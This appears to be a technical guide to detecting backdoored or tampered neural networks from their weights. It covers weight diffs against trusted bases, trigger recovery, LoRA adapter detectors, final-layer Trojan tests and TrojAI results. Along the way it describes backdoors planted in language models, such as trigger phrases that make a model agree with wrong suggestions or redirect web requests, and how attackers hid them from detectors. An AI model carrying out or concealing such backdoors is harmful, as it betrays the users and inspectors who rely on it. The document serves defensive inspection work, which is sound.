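| Honest full fine-tuning | All trained tensors | Over 99.99% in the Qwen test | Usually small | Usually high | Up 22 points on the new task |
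| Honest LoRA, merged | Adapted matrices | 69% in the Qwen test | Usually small | Low by design | Up 23 points on the new task |
| Pruning | Usually most weight matrices | The pruned share | Equal to the removed weights | Usually high | Depends on how much is removed |
| Merging | All tensors that differ between the models | Usually nearly all | Depends on how far apart the models are | Depends on the models | Depends on the models |

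The clearest warning sign is a difference confined to a few weights, in places the supplier can't explain. Such a difference can still be innocent, because people also edit weights directly to correct facts or repair faults, and fine-tuning only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

An attacker can also hide a sparse edit by fine-tuning the model afterwards. Nearly every weight would then differ from the trusted copy, and the few important changes would be mixed in with millions of harmless ones. Hong and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can even help the attacker, because it often restored the accuracy lost through their hand edits while leaving the backdoor largely intact.

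## Comparing a suspect model with a trusted copy of its base

Subtracting a trusted base from a suspect model recovers every change that anyone made to the weights, but it doesn't separate harmful changes from honest ones. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, ordinary training may account for nearly all of the difference. The inspector therefore needs to know what an ordinary difference looks like, and should work in this order:

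1. Confirm that the suspect descends from the base its supplier names.
2. Match up the two models' tensors.
3. Subtract each base tensor from its counterpart in the suspect.
4. Measure the differences.
5. Do the same with clean fine-tunes of that base, and look for anything that only the suspect has.

### Confirming the base

Two independently trained networks have unrelated weights even if they share an architecture, so subtracting one from the other reveals nothing about tampering. Suppliers often don't name a base. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent.

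Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test for shared ancestry using only the weights. Most modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. In a simple block, one matrix carries the input to a layer of hidden neurons, and a second carries the result back. Multiplying the second matrix by the first gives a square matrix M. Training makes the diagonal of M stand out even in unrelated networks, so the method first removes the diagonal's average:

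R = M − (tr(M)/d)·I

Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), its diagonal averages −2, and R has the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1). The method then computes the cosine similarity between the R of each block and the R of the matching block in the other model. This similarity is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The lineage score is the average similarity over all blocks.

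Thakur and Khoury compared Meta's language model LLaMA-2 7B with ten others. Two of its fine-tuned descendants scored 0.995 and 0.996. A third, CodeLlama, which had much more training on program code, scored 0.336. None of the seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004.

Two models count as related if their score exceeds that of every independent model tried. With only seven such models, an unrelated model could have up to a one in eight chance of passing, so the formal guarantee is weak. The gap between 0.0004 and 0.336 is much more reassuring.

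A simpler test would take the cosine similarity of the weights themselves, but anyone can defeat it by shuffling the hidden neurons in a block, reordering the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second in the same way. The block still computes the same function, and M stays the same, but the weights no longer line up. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons of four public fine-tunes, the simpler test lost more than 93% of its signal each time, while the lineage score didn't change.

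The modelDNA tool is more convenient for large models because it reads only 100 to 300 MB of a 7-billion-parameter model, instead of about 15 GB. It combines several similarity measures computed from the same positions in every model. Bin Adil and Aamir tried it on 13 public models with documented parents. It picked the right parent for all 13 and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

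The tool was less reliable at telling closely related models apart. A fine-tune of Mistral-7B can match versions 0.1 and 0.3 of that model about equally well. The inspector should then subtract each version separately from the suspect model, because the one that leaves the smaller difference is probably the real parent. If the supplier merged several models, there is no single parent to subtract. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate the proportions of such a mixture from the weights. For one merge of three models, they got 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, while its creator had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. An inspector could subtract trusted copies of the parents mixed in the estimated proportions, but has to know which models to try.

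A backdoored fine-tune is still derived from its base, so it passes all these tests. Benign fine-tuning can also be almost undetectable with them. One fine-tune in the modelDNA study had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and the tool misclassified it as a quantized copy.

### Matching up the tensors

As with converted copies, the inspector first has to undo any renaming, splitting or transposing of tensors. The converter that makes GGUF files from Llama-type models also reorders the rows of two attention tensors, and modelDNA has to reverse this before comparing the tensors. If the inspector skips such a step, nearly every entry will appear to have changed by a large amount.

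If the tensor layouts match but the differences are still huge, someone may have reordered the neurons. Matching algorithms can pair each neuron with its closest counterpart in the base, so that the weights can be meaningfully subtracted. The supplier should have to explain the reordering, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons.

The trusted copy should also have the same numerical precision as the suspect, or the comparison will be full of rounding differences. The comparison should include every stored tensor, buffers as well as trainable parameters.

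### Four measurements for each tensor

The share of changed entries and the largest single change are easy to compute. The third measurement is the relative Frobenius norm, which gives the overall size of the change. To get a matrix's Frobenius norm, square every entry, add up the squares and take the square root. Dividing the norm of the difference by the norm of the base tensor gives the relative value:

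‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, where ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

The singular values measure how simple the pattern of change is. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each made by multiplying a column by a row, and each singular value gives the strength of one of them. The number of nonzero singular values is the rank. The squares of the singular values sum to the squared Frobenius norm, so the inspector can calculate the share of the change that comes from the strongest rank-one matrices.

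The three changes to the small layer that introduced the idea of rank give these results:

| Change to W | Entries changed | Largest change | Relative Frobenius norm | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 becomes 6 | 1 of 6 | 5.9 | 250% | 5.9 and 0 |
| (0.01, −0.02, 0.03) added to the top row, twice as much to the bottom row | 6 of 6 | 0.06 | 3.6% | 0.084 and 0 |
| 0.1 added to one entry in each row, in different columns | 2 of 6 | 0.1 | 6.0% | 0.1 and 0.1 |

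The first change is easy to notice because it is large. The second is small and alters every entry, as fine-tuning would, and its low rank is visible only in the singular values.

The inspector doesn't need to compute singular values for biases and other one-dimensional tensors. They can flatten each filter of a convolutional image encoder into one row of a matrix.

### A rank-one change to a 4096 by 4096 matrix

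Matrices with 4,096 rows and columns are common in language models with about 7 billion parameters. Each has 16,777,216 entries. Suppose that the base weights are typically about 0.02 in size, so that the matrix has a Frobenius norm of 0.02 × 4,096 = 81.92. An attacker adds

ΔW = 0.0001·uvᵀ

where u is a column and vᵀ a row of 4,096 numbers, each either 1 or −1. Every one of the 16.8 million entries moves up or down by 0.0001. This is half a percent of a typical weight, and a histogram of the weights would look the same as before.

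The Frobenius norm of the change is 0.0001 × 4,096 = 0.4096, or 0.5% of the base's norm. The change has only one nonzero singular value, which is also 0.4096. If the attacker had instead chosen the sign of each entry's change at random, the first three measurements would be the same, but the largest singular value would be only about 0.0128, with thousands of others not far below it.

A change this small can still matter because its effects add up for some inputs. If the input is v, each output moves by 0.4096, which is 32% of the base matrix's typical output of about 1.28 for an input of that size. For an unrelated input made of ones and minus ones, most of the contributions cancel, and a typical output moves by about 0.0064, or 0.5%.

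In a real file, the other singular values wouldn't be exactly zero, because saving the matrix with 16 bits per weight rounds every entry. The inspector should look for one or a few values far above the rest.

After a formula-based edit such as ROME, the difference can also show what the attacker edited. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing* does this for language models. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) takes the rank of the difference as the number of edits. ROME's formula divides the edited subject's key k by C, the summary of the matrix's normal inputs, so multiplying the difference by C brings the key back:

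ΔW·C = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀC = Λkᵀ

The singular vectors of this product give the direction of the key, or the space spanned by several keys. The method then runs the original model on a list of candidate subjects and ranks them by how well their internal vectors fit. It needs a good estimate of C and a list that includes the right subject.

A strong edit may be visible even without subtracting the trusted copy. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tries to undo edits by removing the largest singular components of the edited matrix itself. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) adjusts individual entries within those components, aiming to reverse one edit and leave others in place. An inspector with a trusted copy can restore the original matrix instead.

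### Why fine-tuned backdoors are harder to see

Training usually produces a much more complex difference. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned a language model with 270 million parameters and examined matrices that can have up to 640 nonzero singular values. In three of the fine-tuned models, the 16 largest singular values of the change in a typical layer accounted for only 15 to 19% of its squared norm. The difference contained the backdoor, but its singular values alone wouldn't have revealed it.

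The overall size of the difference is no more helpful. In the small language models studied in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a clean fine-tune differed from its base by only 0.06 to 0.11% of the base weights' norm, and a backdoored one needn't differ by much more.

For these models, the inspector can look for the inputs affected by the difference between the suspect model and the trusted copy. This is easier with a language model than with an image encoder, because a language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) from a fixed vocabulary, and a program can try every token.

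### Recovering the trigger

Khilar trained models to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often included a wrong suggestion from the user, which the models learned to ignore. But the backdoored models agreed with the user whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. Their training data also contained similar phrases that had no such effect, so a method couldn't succeed just by finding a phrase the model had seen often.

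The method gives each token k a salience score at each layer it reads:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ over the layer's input matrices

Here x(k) is the token's vector when it reaches that layer. To obtain it, Khilar runs only the trusted base model, not the suspect, on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the results. The score is the length of the vector produced by applying the weight difference to x(k), so it measures how much the changed weights alter the layer's response to that token.

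For the edit from 0.1 to 6 in the small layer, a token represented by (1, 2, 0) has a salience of 0, and one represented by (0, 0, 1) has a salience of 5.9. If the edit is part of a backdoor, the second token is a good candidate for the trigger.

#### Why the raw scores fail

Fine-tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task, because these directions come from the base model. Some tokens therefore get high salience scores in every fine-tune. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the salience scores of two unrelated clean models.

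The remedy is to ask whether a token's score is high for this particular fine-tune. Khilar computes the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes, takes each token's mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k), and standardises the suspect's score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token has a salience of 5.0 in the suspect model, with a clean mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardised score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. Another token has a salience of only 1.2, but its clean mean is 0.6 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so it scores 6 and ranks far higher.

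This takes at least six clean fine-tunes. Five supply the means and standard deviations, and the method subtracts the sixth from the suspect instead of subtracting the base. The fine-tunes don't have to be for the suspect's task. Khilar tried both versions in three test cases and found the trigger in all three with the standardised scores, but in none with the raw scores.

The method reads five of the first nine layers and scores the attention and feed-forward parts separately. It keeps each token's highest score and reports the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters.

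#### Results on ordinary backdoors

Khilar wrote down the full procedure before running the main test. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top token was an exact piece of the trigger phrase. Eight of these were in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two language models with about 360 million parameters each. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, so an auditor would have to guess only the rest of the phrase. The method also succeeded on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because that model had learned the question-answering task poorly.

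The test was fair but not completely independent, because the experiments used to choose which layers to read had already included the GPT-2 triggers.

#### False positives

A simpler use of the same scores is to detect whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the alarm threshold at the highest score among clean models set aside for this purpose. At first, this gave false alarms for two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights.

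Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's difference to the typical size for clean models before comparing them. The method then raised no alarms on the six clean models and still detected every backdoored model in that test. But six models are too few to show that the false positive rate is low, since a detector with a 39% rate would still have a 5% chance of raising no alarms on them.

An inspector rarely knows how a supplier trained a model, so clean fine-tunes made with the inspector's own settings may not show how much untampered models vary.

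#### Attackers who know the method

Khilar also tested attackers who tried to avoid detection. When they left some of the layers that the method reads unchanged, it still identified the trigger in 12 of 14 cases. When they avoided all of those layers and disguised the gap, recovery fell to 0 of 16. When they took the salience score into account during training, recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every strength tried, with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy.

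In this last group, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting the top candidate from each place would have included the trigger, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

#### What to do with a recovered trigger

Finding the trigger doesn't show which weights make the backdoor work. Khilar restored the base values of all the weights that the method had read, but the attack success rate was still 0.97. In another model, the attacker's attempt to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it, but the method still recovered the trigger. An inspector should therefore test whether a recovered phrase activates a backdoor before accusing anyone.

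Deleting the recovered token from users' prompts worked better than restoring weights. It reduced the average attack success rate across six backdoors from 1.00 to 0.05 without lowering clean accuracy. One further round of clean fine-tuning left the rate at 0.99.

The models in the main tests had at most 0.5 billion parameters, and all the backdoors involved the same task and the same harmful behaviour. The result is impressive for small models, but it is not known whether it holds for models many times larger.

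### Finding the backdoor's effect

Bulut's method looks for a backdoor's behavior rather than its trigger. The test models wrote code for web requests. When a secret phrase appeared in the task, the backdoored models wrote code that sent the request to a different address, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

A script translates the weight difference into words and writes a one-page summary. One part of the page lists tokens that line up with the strongest directions of change. Another lists the words that the changed weights favour in place of tokens common in the model's normal answers. For one backdoored model, the page showed that the update favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", which was not the case for any of 22 clean fine-tunes.

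GPT-6 Astra then read each page together with a short description of what the update was supposed to change. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly every time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. When the description permitted the new address, it flagged only one of the 47. Using the description is an advantage over a detector that produces only a score, because the same change can be legitimate for one customer and an attack on another.

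The method was much less successful with other backdoors. It found 6 of 15 that added a web request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Bulut had designed the page with the main backdoor in mind.

Running the model in a simple test worked slightly better on the main backdoor and required no knowledge of the trigger. The test gave the base and the suspect six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, and listed the words to which the suspect assigned at least twice the probability that the base did. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47. The backdoor had apparently made the model a little more likely to predict the false address even without the trigger. An attacker could try to train this effect away, and Bulut didn't test attackers who knew either method.

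*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also translates weight differences into words, layer by layer. With an improved translation method, it found every backdoor it tested. Two results had looked like detections when the only comparison was with the base model, but comparison with clean fine-tunes showed that they weren't. Like Khilar's correlation of 0.78, this is a good reason not to interpret a weight difference without clean fine-tunes to compare it with.

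### Detectors for LoRA adapters

A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference, BA, so an inspector who has the adapter as a separate file doesn't need to subtract anything. If the supplier has merged the adapter into the model, subtracting the trusted base recovers BA, apart from rounding errors.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, describe each adapter with 20 numbers. These are five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer:

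- the largest singular value
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- how evenly the singular values are spread
- how often extreme entries occur

For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, researchers trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier then labelled 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without error. The new adapters were made the same way as the training adapters, with the same two kinds of trigger, and each changed only one layer. The result therefore shows that the classifiers work on adapters like those in the training set, but adapters from unknown sources will vary much more.

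Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found an even simpler signal in adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The adapters adapted the model to recognise malicious prompts, but with a poisoned adapter, a trigger phrase made the model classify such prompts as harmless. Lelle measured the size of the change in each of the 196 matrices an adapter modified, then took the standard deviation of these sizes. This standard deviation was higher for every poisoned adapter than for any clean one, giving an AUC of 1.000.

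This perfect score is in-sample, because Lelle tried 19 statistics and set the threshold on the same adapters used to calculate the score. Only four of those adapters were clean, and the lowest value for a poisoned adapter was just 1% above the highest value for a clean one.

When Lelle repeated the experiment with the 7B version of the same model, the AUC fell to 0.645, often quoted as 0.65.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
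|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Poisoned adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Values for clean adapters, × 10⁻⁵ | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Values for poisoned adapters, × 10⁻⁵ | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

The main cause was the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. Poisoning moved the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' values in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. None of the other statistics that Lelle tried on the 7B model had an AUC above 0.70.

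Comparing the two model sizes shows that a statistic that detects poisoning perfectly on one model may be of little use on another. Even within the 1.5B model, a threshold set for adapters of rank 16 missed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. On Llama 3.2 1B, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but a related statistic perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Two sizes of one model family are too few to establish that detection generally gets harder with scale.

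The two studies also differ on what a poisoned adapter looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the change was the weakest of their five clues and that the concentration of singular values was a much stronger one. Lelle found that size worked best and that several measures of concentration were close to chance. The adapters had different tasks and changed different layers, so both findings may be correct, but an inspector can't know in advance which clue to trust.

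For adapters, tests that run the model were more dependable. Bulut's weight summary detected none of 48 backdoored adapters, while the comparison of word probabilities detected 41. Lelle gave the models a set of possible trigger phrases and looked for unusual responses. With thresholds from the 1.5B model, this test correctly classified all seven 7B adapters and all four Llama adapters, though these samples are small.

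### What could work on vision encoders

The subtraction and the four measurements apply to any network with a trusted base, and the lineage score may too. The score relies on a diagonal pattern that Thakur and Khoury found in vision transformers and in ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks. But they tested the score itself only on language models and small simple networks.

The adapter statistics don't depend on words either, so an inspector could compute them for an adapted image encoder. The inspector would have to set the thresholds using clean adapters for the same encoder, trained with several seeds and recipes. Lelle's results suggest that thresholds based on anything less could be misleading.

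Size is less of an obstacle with image encoders than with language models. Many image encoders have a few hundred million parameters, about as many as the models in Khilar's tests, and training half a dozen clean fine-tunes of one is affordable.

The main obstacle is that a vision encoder has no vocabulary to rank. Khilar's method can score all 49,152 tokens because the list is complete, whereas no one can list every pixel pattern an attacker might use as a trigger. An inspector could run the trusted encoder on a large collection of image patches and rank them by salience, but this would find the trigger only if the collection contained something similar.

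The first layer of a vision transformer partly avoids this problem. It multiplies the pixels of each small patch by a matrix, so each input-side singular vector has one number per pixel and colour, and the inspector can display it as a picture. If the attacker changed that layer to detect a visible pattern, the pattern might appear in the picture. If the attacker changed only later layers, the first layer would show no difference.

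Bulut's method has a similar problem on the output side, since an encoder produces feature vectors instead of words. CLIP is a partial exception because it also has a text encoder. An inspector might use the text encoder's vectors for class names to check whether a change in the image encoder's last layer pushes pictures towards a particular class. The text encoder also has a vocabulary, so an inspector could in principle use Khilar's method to search it for trigger words. None of the studies described here reports results for either idea.

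*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes closest to a test on images. For each class, it multiplies a class vector by weights from the network's early layers and counts the unusually large results, on the theory that a backdoor creates a shortcut from an early layer to the attacker's class. The count gave no clear sign of one attack, TrojanNN, and it requires class vectors, which a bare encoder lacks.

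For a bare encoder, the most practical approach is to make the four measurements for every tensor in the suspect and in several clean fine-tunes, then look for tensors where the suspect's values fall outside the clean range. This could expose a sparse or low-rank edit like those Claude made in ShieldGemma's vision encoder. It is much less likely to expose a backdoor that was trained in, as Jia and colleagues did, because such training can spread small changes through the whole encoder.

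## Looking for anomalies when no trusted copy exists

When a supplier trains a network from scratch, or won't say which base model it used, the inspector has no trusted weights to compare it with. The inspector can still compare parts of the network with each other, or compare the network with others of the same kind. These comparisons can at best give a reason to suspect a backdoor, and they can't show whether a file is the published model.

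### A test that needs only the suspect

In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues proposed a test for image classifiers that takes a few lines of arithmetic and uses only the final layer's weight matrix, which has one row per class. The network scores each class by taking the dot product of its row with z, the feature vector from the previous layer, and predicts the class with the highest score.

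Training on triggered pictures should leave a mark in the row of the attacker's target class. With cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, each picture changes row i by

ΔWᵢ = η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z

Here η is the learning rate, yᵢ is 1 for the picture's labelled class and 0 for all others, and ŷᵢ is the probability the network currently assigns to class i. The bracket is positive only for the labelled class, so the update adds a multiple of z to that class's row and subtracts a multiple of z from every other row.

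Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a bird and labels it "truck". The features are z = (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), the learning rate is 0.1, and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.1 and "bird" a probability of 0.8. The truck row changes by 0.1 × 0.9 × z = (0.018, 0.081, 0.036), which raises its average weight by 0.045. The bird row changes by −0.1 × 0.8 × z, which lowers its average by 0.04.

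Each row gains features only from pictures of its own class in clean training, but the target row gains features from every class in poisoned training, because a picture of a bird with a small trigger in the corner still produces mostly bird features. Many image classifiers also pass z through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The gains can then only increase weights, so the target row should end up with an unusually high average.

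To decide whether the highest average is unusual, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

Take a classifier with eight classes and these row averages: −0.010, −0.009, −0.008, −0.007, −0.006, −0.005, −0.003 and 0.012. Then

Q = (0.012 − (−0.003)) / (0.012 − (−0.010)) = 0.015 / 0.022 ≈ 0.68

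For eight values, the threshold at 90% confidence is 0.468. The inspector would therefore suspect a backdoor that targets the class whose average is 0.012. If that average were 0.000 instead, Q would be 0.003 / 0.010 = 0.30, and the test would not flag that class. Doubling every weight in the layer leaves Q unchanged, so the inspector doesn't need to know how large the weights normally are.

### How often the test is right

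Fields and colleagues tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from the TrojAI programme. When the triggers were small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 3.8% of the clean ones.

Other triggers were Instagram-style filters that altered the whole picture, and these were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false positive rate of 9%, but its table gives 16.3% at that false positive rate. The table also shows that 4.7% of backdoored models went undetected even when 44.6% of clean models were flagged. The 2% figure is probably a mistake.

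The test also separated 40 backdoored traffic-sign classifiers from 20 clean ones without error. Classes in that task have between 210 and 2,250 training images each, but the target row stood out whether the attacker chose the rarest class or the most common one. Heavier poisoning tended to give a higher Q, so an attacker who wants a more reliable trigger may have to accept a backdoor that is easier to detect.

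Detection failed on a classifier that estimates people's ages. The attack raised the target row's average as expected, but that average had been unusually low beforehand, so it ended up looking ordinary. The increase wasn't apparent from the suspect model's weights alone, though subtracting a clean copy's weights would have revealed it.

Fields and colleagues then trained backdoored models with a penalty on the gap between the target row's average and those of the other rows. This hid the signal, but clean accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. Many of the target row's weights also clustered at the same small negative value, which was easy to see in a plot. An attacker who knew that inspectors look for such clusters would presumably try to remove them too.

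### Where the final-layer test breaks down

Two papers from May 2026, both led by Yinbo Yu, retested the method on larger collections of models and proposed rivals to it. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that it detected 64.08% of 1,200 backdoored classifiers and flagged 11.43% of 210 clean ones. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reported a detection rate of 57.78% and a false positive rate of 15.51% on a slightly larger set. Both groups tuned the threshold separately for each architecture and dataset, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the drop.

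The test found every backdoor in GoogLeNet, a convolutional design, but failed on vision transformers. In a vision transformer, the last step before the classifier usually normalises the features, so they can be negative as well as positive, and adding them to a row doesn't necessarily raise its average. The test also ignores the class's bias, which some attacks raise instead of changing the row's weights.

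The derivation also assumes that the backdoor was learned in training, so it doesn't apply when someone writes new values directly into the file. The test might still catch Hong and colleagues' hand edits, which increase the last-layer weights leading to the target class, but an attacker can edit the weights in other ways. The two 2026 papers include an attack called DFBA, which edits a classifier's parameters directly in about 11 milliseconds. The final-layer test detected it in all 32 ResNet-18 models but in only one of 32 VGG16 models.

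Several target classes can mask one another by lowering Q. If the second-largest average in the example were 0.010 instead of −0.003, Q would fall to 0.002 / 0.022 ≈ 0.09, even though two rows would stand apart from the rest.

This test can't be applied directly to a feature extractor, because a bare encoder has no rows for classes. The inspector could build a classifier on top of the encoder and test its final layer, but the backdoor isn't in that layer's weights. In their study of random probing, Yu and colleagues tried this on 120 classifiers built on backdoored encoders, half of them made with Jia and colleagues' BadEncoder attack, and the final-layer test flagged only three.

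The signal is also missing from some language models. In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) examined versions of nine pretrained models, including CodeBERT and CodeT5, fine-tuned as an attacker might have done. Some classified programs as vulnerable or not, and others judged whether two pieces of code did the same thing. The triggers were a line of code with no effect or a renamed variable. Both tasks have two classes, and Q always equals 1 with two rows, so the researchers compared the full distributions of the two rows' weights and saw no shift in any model.

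They then froze all the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier, which should have forced the backdoor into the layer they were examining. In the four models where this produced a working backdoor, the target row still looked normal. Hussain and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the change over more weights and that these triggers need only small changes. The final features of such models, like those of vision transformers, usually take both positive and negative values, which may also matter.

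### Learning from a collection of models

Another way to identify anomalies is to train a detector on many networks whose history is known. The TrojAI programme made this possible on a large scale through a series of rounds, each built around a task such as recognising images, answering questions or detecting malware. NIST supplied networks labelled clean or backdoored, and research teams used them to build detectors. A server then ran each detector on networks the teams had never seen and posted the results on a public leaderboard. The programme first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises misplaced confidence, and later by AUC, which doesn't.

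A detector of this kind needs to turn millions of weights into a manageable list of numbers. One TrojAI team used simple statistics of each tensor:

- the mean, variance and other moments, which describe how the weights spread and how common extreme values are
- several norms
- the singular values, and summaries of them
- the stable rank, ‖W‖² divided by the square of the largest singular value, which is low when one pattern dominates the matrix

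The edit to the small layer from the first section, which changes 0.1 to 6, affects all of them:

| Statistic of W | Original | With the 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38 | 1.37 |
| Frobenius norm | 2.36 | 6.45 |
| Largest singular value | 2.09 | 6.11 |
| Stable rank | 1.27 | 1.11 |

An inspector who sees only the right-hand column can't tell whether 1.11 is low. The detector learns what counts as low from the labelled networks, using a standard classifier such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

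Looking for large norms, without training a detector, failed to separate clean from backdoored image classifiers in TrojAI's eleventh round, although a network that reacts strongly to a small trigger ought to have large weights somewhere. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024), the average norms of the two groups overlapped so heavily that the best threshold was right half the time, the same as guessing. A random forest given the norm of each tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the norms do contain some information about tampering. That information lies in how the norms combine, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

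### Using the weights themselves

Summary statistics discard most of the information in a weight file, so Huster and colleagues asked whether a detector could use the raw weights. They used logistic regression, one of the simplest methods in machine learning, to treat each parameter as a separate feature and look for a weighted sum that is high for backdoored networks and low for clean ones.

A network may have a hundred million weights while the collection has a few hundred networks, so some weights will separate the clean networks from the backdoored ones by chance. With 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks of 11 million weights each, about the size of ResNet-18, the weight that best separated the two groups would have an AUC of about 0.8 on those networks if the weights varied independently and none were related to the backdoor. A result on the networks used for training therefore means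 very little, and only networks held back for testing can show whether the detector works.

The researchers first divided each tensor by its standard deviation so that networks with generally larger weights didn't distort the comparison. Where all the networks came from one base, they also subtracted the base's weights. They then cut the number of features in two steps. They trained a small detector on each tensor and kept the 25 tensors whose detectors did best on held-out networks. From those tensors, they kept the 1,000 weights that individually best separated clean networks from backdoored ones.

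#### Why the order of neurons matters

Comparing the weights at the same position in different networks makes sense only if they have the same function in each. Often they don't, because of neuron shuffling, which also makes the simpler ancestry test fail.

The small layer shows why shuffling neurons doesn't affect the output. For the input (1, 2, 0) it outputs (−1.2, 2.5), which a ReLU turns into (0, 2.5). If the next layer multiplies these numbers by 3 and 4 and adds the results, it outputs 0·3 + 2.5·4 = 10. Swapping the two rows of W, the two entries of b, and the 3 and the 4 changes the hidden values to (2.5, 0), but the output is still 2.5·4 + 0·3 = 10. The same holds for every input. A layer with 256 neurons has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ equivalent orders.

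Networks trained from different random weights end up with their neurons in different orders, but networks fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its order, so their weights line up.

Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the values in each tensor. For the small layer, sorting gives −1.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 2.0, whichever row comes first. Replacing the 0.1 with 6.0 changes the list to −1.0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 2.0, 6.0. The detector can then learn from values such as the largest or tenth-largest weight in a tensor, but sorting discards each weight's original position.

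They tested sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose organisers had trained classifiers from random weights and designed the backdoors to evade detection. They also tested it on fine-tuned classifiers from TrojAI's eleventh round. These are the AUCs:

| Networks | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small convolutional network | Random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
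| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Everyday objects in 10 classes, ResNet-18 | Random weights | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Everyday objects in 100 classes, ResNet-18 | Random weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Pretrained model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Pretrained model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Pretrained model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

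Sorting made the method work on networks trained from scratch but destroyed useful information about position on fine-tuned ones. The paper calls this loss slight, which fits the round's leaderboard, where both versions scored 0.99, but not the last two rows of the table. An inspector without a trusted base is more likely to be examining networks trained from scratch, where sorting helps.

Another TrojAI team built neural networks that read raw weights and give the same answer whatever the order of the neurons. On small malware detectors, these networks achieved an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 when the team used histograms of the weights instead. The method needed too much memory for larger models. Ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights exceeded the 24 GB on the team's graphics processor.

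### Results from TrojAI

The final report by Reese and colleagues gives results for both approaches. The table shows AUCs on hidden test networks. The last column gives the best result from any other method on the leaderboard at the time of the linear tests.

| Round and task | Weight statistics | Linear, base subtracted | Linear, nothing subtracted | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
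| 11, image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | – | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
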